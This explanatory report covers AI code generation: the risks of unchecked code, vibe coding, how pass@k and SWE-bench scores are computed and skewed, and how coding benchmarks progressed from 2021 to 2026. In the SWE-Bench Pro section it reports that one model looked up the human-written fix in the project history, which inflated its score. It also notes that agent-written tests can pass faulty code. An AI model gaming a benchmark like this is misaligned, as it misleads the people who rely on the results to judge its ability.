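# Code generation from natural-language instructions: how far it has improved, and the risks of using its output unchecked

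## What code generation is and what it means to leave code unchecked

Code generation means producing program code from a request in ordinary language. Someone types "write a function that removes duplicate names from this list", and a language model returns the function in Python or another programming language. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces automatic help for programmers back to IntelliSense, a 1996 Microsoft feature that suggested the next name in a line by looking it up in a table. Statistical tools, which followed from about 2018, could finish a line but could not compose several lines of new logic.

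That changed in July 2021, when *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT language model with extra training on public code.

### How a language model comes to write programs

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol. In training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers to make each actual next token slightly more probable. To produce text, the software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end, and repeats.

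A language model predicts Python the same way it predicts English. Public code also contains a lot of English that explains the Python beside it, such as comments, bug reports and the short descriptions programmers put at the top of functions. To predict this mix of English and code well, a model has to predict which code belongs with which description. When it is given a description and the first line of a function, its most likely continuation is often a working function.

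OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on 159 gigabytes of Python, filtered from 54 million projects on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's public code. The extra training raised the model's score on a set of short programming problems from 0% to 28.8%.

A model at this stage only continues text. Given one programming exercise, it may well produce another, because exercises often come in lists. Developers correct this with instruction training. They show the model many requests paired with good answers. They usually also have people or other models rank competing answers, then adjust the model towards the highest-ranked ones.

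A further stage of training uses test results. The model produces many attempts at a programming task, a computer runs each attempt against tests, and the training makes outputs like the successful ones more probable. Code suits this method unusually well because a computer can check the results. But the training rewards only what the tests measure. If no test covers security, an insecure program that works gets the same reward as a secure one.

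The software also picks each token partly at random from the probable ones, so the same request can produce a correct program one time and a faulty one the next. Checking one program therefore doesn't show that another is correct.

### Three ways of asking for code

The oldest of the three is completion inside an editor. GitHub Copilot, which ran on a production version of Codex, opened as a preview in June 2021. The programmer types a comment or the first line of a function, the tool shows a suggestion, and the programmer can accept it with a keystroke. The suggestion is usually short and appears where the programmer is already looking.

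Generating code through chat became common with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. A person asks for a whole program, copies the answer into a file, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat. From 2023, editors such as Cursor put the chat window next to the project's files, so programmers no longer had to copy the code and could approve or reject each proposed change in the editor.

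The third way is to hand a whole task to a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, extracts commands from that text, runs them, and feeds the results back as more text. Michels and colleagues place the shift to agents in 2024 and 2025. Their most extreme case is the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents at once on a single project without reading what they wrote.

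With each of these steps, the tool writes more code before a person looks at it, from a few lines with completion, to a file with chat, to a change across a whole project with an agent.

The best cross-industry estimate is that agents now write about 47% of code. It comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 by a company that sells programming tools. On average, respondents said they wrote 38% of their code with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. The averages add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from bands and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so the 47% is rough. It also depends on how well respondents remembered a month's work. Only about 22% said that agents wrote more than four fifths of their code.

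AI companies report higher shares for themselves. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) puts AI-generated code at 75% of all new code at the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the lines added to its main codebase in May 2026. Both companies sell models that write code, and neither is a typical employer of programmers.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched nearly 12,800 public projects started after August 2025 for files and records that coding agents leave behind. They found these traces in at least 72% of the projects, compared with 26% of older ones. These figures include any project where someone used an agent, even if the agent didn't write most of the code.

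### From a request to released software

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download old invoices. A developer tells a coding agent to add a page for this.

To generate the code, the agent searches the project, finds the folder that holds the invoices, and writes the new page. The request did not say that customers should see only their own invoices, which a good programmer would take for granted. The model may or may not write code that enforces this rule. At this stage, the developer can guard against the omission only by reading the code or by having written a fuller request.

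*Execution.* The agent starts the program to see whether the page loads. Once running, the code can reach whatever the developer's account can reach, including files, passwords and the network. The developer can guard against this by approving each command by hand or by running everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can touch. Both slow the work down, and a developer in a hurry can skip them.

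Someone should now test that the page returns the right invoice. Often the agent writes these tests too, and they can repeat a misunderstanding in the code and so pass even though the code is wrong. The developer can skip this check by having no tests, or in effect by accepting the agent's tests without reading them.

The developer saves the work as one or more commits, which are recorded steps in the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer accepts or sends back. The maintainer is supposed to read the change during this review, but nothing on the screen shows whether someone who clicked "approve" has read it.

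Merging adds the change to the main copy of the code, which the rest of the team builds on. A project can require automatic checks before a merge. At Anthropic, for example, an automated Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in every proposed change before it can be merged. A project without such a rule depends entirely on the human reviewer.

*Release.* The shop puts the new page on its public servers. This is the last chance for security testing to protect customers, but also when testing is easiest to skip, because the page already works.

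Coding agents put pressure on code review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of coding activity to follow 718 firms as they adopted AI tools. Coding agents raised lines written by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the finished work recorded in the firms' task trackers did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a demand for revisions. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck at the company too. Reviewers in the 718 firms were evidently still reading the code, at least on average. But a team with more pull requests than it can read has to let them wait, hire more reviewers, or read less, and reading less has no immediate downside.

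### Tests, scanners and catalogues of flaws

A functional test is a small program that checks whether code gives the expected output for chosen inputs. For the invoice page, a test might log in as a customer, request invoice 1042 and confirm that the page returns it. Passing shows that the code works for that input but gives little evidence about others. Suppose the page takes a file name from the web address and opens whatever file has that name. It would pass the test, but it would also send other files from the server to anyone who supplied a name pointing outside the invoice folder. This kind of flaw, which lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend, is called a vulnerability.

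Two kinds of tools look for such flaws. One, static analysis, searches the source code for insecure patterns without running it. It can cover every line, including lines that no test reaches, but it misses flaws its rules do not describe and raises false alarms over code that only looks dangerous. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on code from GitHub Copilot in which the scanner CodeQL found the weakness being checked for in 18% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%.

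A dynamic security test runs the code on a hostile input and observes what happens. For the invoice page, the tester would request a file outside the folder and see whether the server delivers it. A failure is strong evidence of a flaw because the program has actually misbehaved, but a pass shows only that the code withstood the hostile inputs the tester tried. Security tests also mean little on their own, since a program that does nothing would pass them, so researchers increasingly run functional and security tests on the same code.

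The field takes its vocabulary from two public lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, catalogues *types* of weakness. One is CWE-117, log injection, in which a program copies outside input into its activity log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can use them to forge entries. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists *specific* vulnerabilities found in released software, such as CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in the logging library Log4j. Newly generated code can contain a CWE weakness, but the flaw will not have a CVE number until the code is released and somebody finds and reports it, so CVE counts miss undiscovered flaws.

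### Three things "unchecked" can mean

Code is unchecked when someone runs, merges or releases it without either a review by a person or an adequate automatic check. Each of these three actions puts different people at risk.

Running code without isolation endangers the developer's machine and everything that machine can reach. The harm can come within seconds, before there is a pull request to review. For example, if a command deletes the wrong folder, reviewing the command afterwards won't restore the folder.

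Merging code that nobody has read causes problems more slowly. Flaws that the tests miss enter the main codebase, and when something breaks later, nobody on the team knows how that part works. Whether an automatic reviewer can adequately replace a human reader is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a colour change and a change to a login page.

Releasing code without security testing puts the risk on customers and other outsiders, who had no say in the decision. Human review does not remove that risk, because a maintainer can read the invoice page carefully, find it clear and correct, and still not think of a file name that points outside the folder.

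Any of these can happen without the others. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison praises Claude Artifacts, which runs small generated programs in a locked-down browser frame where they cannot contact other sites. Its users routinely run code they have never read, and the isolation contains most accidents. Conversely, a developer may read every line but let an agent run commands on a laptop that stores passwords. Google's statement that engineers approve its AI-generated code covers only review, and it doesn't specify how closely they read the code.

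People do skip these checks. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, 2025) draws on 518 first-hand accounts from 101 blogs, forums and similar practitioner sources. Many of the people describing their work skipped testing, used the output unchanged, or asked the AI tool to check its own work. People who write about their habits online are not a random sample, so the accounts cannot show how common these habits are overall.

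### Vibe coding

The best-known name for leaving code unread is "vibe coding". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined it in a post on X on 2 February 2025 for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back without comment until they went away. He recommended this for throwaway weekend projects. The post drew about 4.5 million views, and by November Collins English Dictionary had named the phrase its word of the year.

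Six weeks after the post, Willison was already objecting to people using "vibe coding" to mean all programming with AI. He defines it as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If someone has reviewed the code, tested it and can explain it to a colleague, they are doing ordinary software development, even if a model wrote it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, makes the same distinction but acknowledges that many people now ignore it.

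Some researchers also use the term in the looser sense. Michels and colleagues adopt Willison's definition, while Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, include any development in which people state their intent in ordinary language and a model generates the code. A finding about "vibe coding" can therefore concern people who read all, some or none of the generated code, and it is worth checking which before relying on it. Even in the strict sense, the term means only that the developer doesn't read the code. The program can still run in a sandbox, and someone can still test its security before release.

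In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software that other people depend on. He compares this to using a service built by another team in the same company, whose code nobody reads line by line either. The comparison bothers him because a model, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time unread code turns out fine, he becomes a little more likely to trust it on an occasion when he should not.

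## How a pass rate is computed

Early evaluations of code generation measured how much the text of a model's program overlapped with a reference answer, often using BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared runs of words. Overlap is a poor guide to whether code works. Two correct solutions to the same exercise, such as a five-line loop and a one-line expression, can share almost no text, and changing a single "<" to "<=" can break a program while leaving its text nearly identical. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

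To compute a pass rate, researchers run the generated code and count an attempt as correct if it passes a set of functional tests. Programming teams commonly apply the same standard before accepting new code.

Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to published exercises are easy to find. They ran the generated programs in a sandbox that blocked nearly all network traffic.

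One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. Codex had a 17% chance of passing on any one attempt. Its chance was 90% when the problem was just to add 1 to every number in a list, and 0.5% when it was to unscramble a string.

### pass@k

With chances like these, a score means little until one knows how many attempts the model had. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all its tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k attempts per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result then varies a lot from one batch to the next. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number of attempts, n (they used 200), counted the c attempts that passed, and computed for each problem:

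pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all failed, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeded. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all problems.

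Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

The Codex formula draws five attempts without putting any back. After one failure, only six of the nine remaining attempts are failures, then five of eight, so each failure makes the next less likely. Computing 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 from the 30% success rate gives 0.832, which is too low because it assumes a 70% chance of failure on all five draws.

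This method is better, even though a user's future attempts don't come from a pile of ten, because the shortcut gives an answer that is too low on average. The shortcut would be exactly right if the model's true success rate on the task were 0.3. But 0.3 is only an estimate from ten attempts, and putting a noisy estimate into this curved formula lowers the average result.

The shortcut's bias shows in a smaller case, where a model with a true success rate of 0.5 makes two attempts. Its true pass@2 is 0.75. The shortcut gives 0 when both attempts fail (a quarter of the time), 0.75 when one passes (half the time) and 1 when both pass (a quarter of the time), for an average of 0.625. The Codex formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same three cases, for the correct average of 0.75. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the Codex estimator as an average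 over every possible set of k attempts from the n observed. Each set is a sample of k independent attempts, so the average is unbiased. The two formulas nearly agree when there are many attempts. With 60 passes out of 200, for example, the Codex formula gives a pass@5 of 0.836 and the shortcut gives 0.832.

A reader cannot work out pass@5 from a published pass@1. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% on both. A model with an even chance of solving every task on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%.

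### At least once, or every time

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues compare it to picking the best attempt with the help of an oracle that already knows the tests. They measured results with and without this oracle for Codex-S, a version of the model with further training on correct standalone functions. When they used the tests to pick from 100 attempts, Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead picked the attempt whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, it solved 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% it solved with a single attempt.

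Pass^k is the probability that *all* k attempts pass, whereas pass@k requires only one to pass. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both and estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of passes in n attempts. The model with 3 passes in 10 attempts has an estimated pass^2 of 3/45, or 0.067, and a pass@2 of 0.533.

Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who will test every attempt and keep a good one, while pass@1 is more relevant for someone who takes the first answer unchecked. If they will do so repeatedly, pass^k matters too. It describes repeated attempts at one task, but the risk also adds up across different tasks. If ten unchecked programs each have a 90% chance of working, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten work is only about 35%.

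A coding agent can solve far more tasks at least once in several attempts than it solves on every attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight coding model, on changes to existing projects. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The stronger Devstral-2 solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% on all five. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of wider software engineering work, found that scores for solving a task on all three attempts were between a third and a half of the scores for solving it at least once in three.

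The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on business workflows rather than programming. Kimi K3 had the highest share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, at 93.9%, but it solved only 17.6% of tasks on all 20. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share solved on all 20, at 47.5%. It was more consistent on code for engineering simulations, where *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) put its chance of passing all three attempts at 77% to 79%, though on only 17 tasks.

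### SWE-bench and changes to whole projects

HumanEval tests standalone functions, but most programming changes existing software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from such changes. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

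The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

To score the patch, the evaluation software applies it to the project and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

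- *Fail-to-pass tests* failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* passed both before and after the human fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else, and a typical task has about 51 of them.

The patch must pass every test in both groups, and there is no partial credit. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the issue describes a function that crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test checks that the function returns the right expression for that text. A patch that fixed the crash but broke another feature covered by the pass-to-pass tests would score zero.

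Most published scores now use a smaller set of 500 tasks, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). To select them, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, with three people judging each task.

### What moves a score besides the model

A SWE-bench score is usually a pass@1, and according to Bjarnason and colleagues most researchers compute it from a single run of each task. Several factors other than the model being tested can change the score.

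The pass rate depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how readily the model picks a less probable token. At 0, it always picks the most probable one. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied attempts make it more likely that at least one will work. The effect differs between models. Bjarnason and colleagues raised DeepSWE-preview's score from 20.4% to 31.4% by moving from temperature 0 to 1.0, but found no significant difference for Devstral-2 between 0 and 0.2.

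Temperature 0 doesn't make runs repeatable either, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks highest. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, on a task from the web framework Django, began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model went straight to one file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it looked through the whole folder and solved the task.

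Such differences also affect the overall benchmark score. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs, and found that each set-up's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. With the variation typical of their results, reliably detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about 9 full benchmark runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Scores for some newer models vary less. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark scored from 0 to 1, found a standard deviation over three runs of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, but about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8.

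A team testing agents on its own work faces a harder problem, since it may have only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared combinations on only three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Some benchmarks now require repeated runs. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which ranks agents on command-line tasks, requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

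The harness can affect the pass rate more than any of this. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one. The effect is smaller for recent models but still large. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* puts it at up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a plain command-line harness, Terminus-2, with OpenAI's own Codex CLI and with the scores that the developers published:

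| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by about 6 points on the shared harness but trails it by about 4 on the developers' own figures. A shared harness is fairer for comparing models, but programmers mostly use a model inside a product built for it, so the developers' figures may be closer to the results they will get.

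The computer running the tests also affects the pass rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and varied only the processor and memory limits. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were 6 points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones, partly because agents could install large software packages without running out of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

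Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before and between actions. More effort often helps, but not always. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "extra high" on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. They ran each task only once per setting and say that losses like these are about as common as chance would produce, so the result doesn't show that extra effort hurts. The increase in cost is clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest levels of spending to $1.24 at the highest.

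*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At low, high and extra-high effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 17, 18 and 16 of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12, 19 and 17. Raising effort from low to extra high multiplied the cost by 2.4 to 4.5.

A model's effort setting can also change what its score measures. In the original SWE-Bench Pro set-up, the project's history sometimes contained the fix a human had written. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When they removed the history and restricted network access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

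### How large the sampling error is

A benchmark is also a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, so its pass rate has sampling error. For a pass rate p on N independent tasks, the usual standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. At a pass rate of 50%, the interval is ±7.7 percentage points on HumanEval's 164 problems and ±4.4 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At 90%, the intervals are ±4.6 and ±2.6 points, respectively.

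Even these ranges can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual method badly understates uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, such as HumanEval. If a model passed all 164 HumanEval problems, the method would give a margin of error of zero, which implies that the model could never fail a similar problem.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 projects. Qiu (2026) measured the effect of this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using the published results of 129 agents. Scores on 40 tasks picked at random had a typical standard deviation of 7.1 points, which rose to 9.0 when all 40 came from two projects.

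These errors are large compared with the gaps at the top of the rankings. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from September 2026 lists the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, with first and second place three tasks apart. Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task is a fairer test than comparing two separate intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this method among others. Even if the leader solved every task the runner-up did and three more, that would be weak evidence that it is better. If two equally good models differed on three tasks, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time by chance.

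Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it doesn't add tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports an average over eight runs on each of ten tasks, using private company code. Its top two agents scored 38.8% and 33.8%, a difference of four successes in 80 attempts each. Because those attempts cover only ten tasks, the scores are a much less reliable guide to performance on new tasks than scores from 80 different tasks would be.

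Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any agent's lead below 3 points on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench until the set-ups are documented and matched. That seems a sensible minimum, because the choice of harness alone can move a score by more than 3 points.

### What a pass establishes

A pass rate measures only agreement with the chosen tests, however precise it is. On SWE-bench, the pass-to-pass tests cover only the behaviour that the project's programmers had thought to test, and about 60% of the original tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the patch has fixed the issue.

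Passing the tests doesn't show that a change is readable or fits the rest of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed. Some tests also reject correct fixes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents.

Functional tests also miss security flaws like the one in the invoice page. A version of pass@k called func-sec@k therefore counts an attempt as a success only if it passes both functional and security tests.

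## Pass rates from 2021 to 2026

In July 2021, GPT-3 could not solve any of HumanEval's 164 problems on a single attempt. GPT-J, an open model whose training text included some code from GitHub, solved 11.4%, and Codex solved 28.8%. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex 100 attempts at each, it solved 70.2% of the problems at least once.

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval's problems in one attempt at each, nearly as many as Codex had solved with a hundred attempts less than two years earlier. OpenAI reported 90.2% for GPT-4o in May 2024, and Anthropic reported 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. A score of 90.2% leaves only 16 problems unsolved, too few to tell strong models apart, so HumanEval was saturated by mid-2024. Its problems had also been public for three years by then, and the training data of later models may well have included solutions to them.

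### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench, which asks for changes to whole projects, was much harder. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks. Later scores mostly refer to SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks left after OpenAI's screening:

| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | 49.0% |
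| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95% |

OpenAI published the GPT-4o score when it released the 500 tasks. Anthropic reported the next three scores itself, and CodingFleet lists them in a review of Fable 5. The 95% comes from another review site, LMMarketCap. By September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's leaderboard all scored above 96%.

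The rise from 2% to 33% overstates how much the models improved. GPT-4o solved only about 16% of the original, unscreened tasks, so the change of tasks alone doubled its score. Claude 2 also had no agent loop. The software around it searched the project for files that shared words with the issue, pasted them into the prompt and took the model's first answer as the patch. The rise from 33% to 95% is easier to interpret because the tasks stayed the same, though the software around the models kept changing.

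By early 2026, OpenAI had concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured much, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3%, GPT-5's score when the benchmark came out in September 2025, to 80.3% eight months later. The score rose about 7 points a month, compared with 3 a month on SWE-bench Verified between August 2024 and November 2025.

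Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often looked up the human fix, so some of the increase on SWE-Bench Pro did not come from better programming. Without this shortcut it scored 59.1%, which is still two and a half times GPT-5's score, so the improvement is probably still large. But OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty, and it no longer recommends the benchmark.

### Coding scores in autumn 2026

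With the older benchmarks worn out, developers now report scores on newer ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, gives these results on two benchmarks for coding agents:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
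| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

Anthropic sells three of these five models and chose which benchmarks to show. Gemini 4 Carbon's FrontierCode score is for medium effort, so it is not directly comparable with the scores for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which both ran at extra high effort. The gain of nearly 17 points from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is too large to put down to ordinary variation between runs.

How much a new release seems to improve depends heavily on the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, makes this easy to see because it gives scores for successive models from two companies:

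| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 42.7% | 63.9% | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 67.4% |

GPT-6 Astra gained about 21 points over its predecessor on the first two benchmarks and 1.4 on DeepSWE. Fable 5.1 gained 11 points on Terminal-Bench but lost about 2.5 on each of the last two. A company or critic could therefore pick a benchmark that shows either a large improvement or almost none. Scores also depend on the benchmark version. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, clearly because the test changed and not because the model got worse.

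OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode 1.1 to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code, avoid creating unnecessary test files, and aim for clean code that a maintainer could merge. OpenAI took the wording from its Codex product and did not tune it for the benchmark. Still, someone using the model without that instruction may not get the same result.

The evidence on OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is less specific to code. In *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) places it tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index and three points behind it on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

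An outside evaluation also supports Fable 5.2's coding gains. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the same underlying model, before its release. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. It based this judgment mainly on a task that involved speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit METR's summary.

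### Measuring difficulty in human working time

A 90% score on HumanEval and a 49% score on FrontierCode are not directly comparable. METR addresses this by measuring how long tasks take people. Its "50% time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Then an agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

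log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that its success falls faster as tasks get longer.

Suppose α is 5, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is 0, so log₂(t) is 5/0.6 and t is about 323 minutes, or 5.4 hours. At an 80% chance, the left side is log(4), or 1.39, and t is about 65 minutes. The model can therefore be described as handling five-hour tasks or one-hour tasks, depending on how often it has to succeed. The 80% figure, or one for a still higher success rate, matters more to someone who plans to use the model's work unchecked. METR does not report figures for higher success rates because estimating them would require many more short tasks.

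The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The 50% chance is an average across tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table shows its estimates, with a later one for Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

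| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

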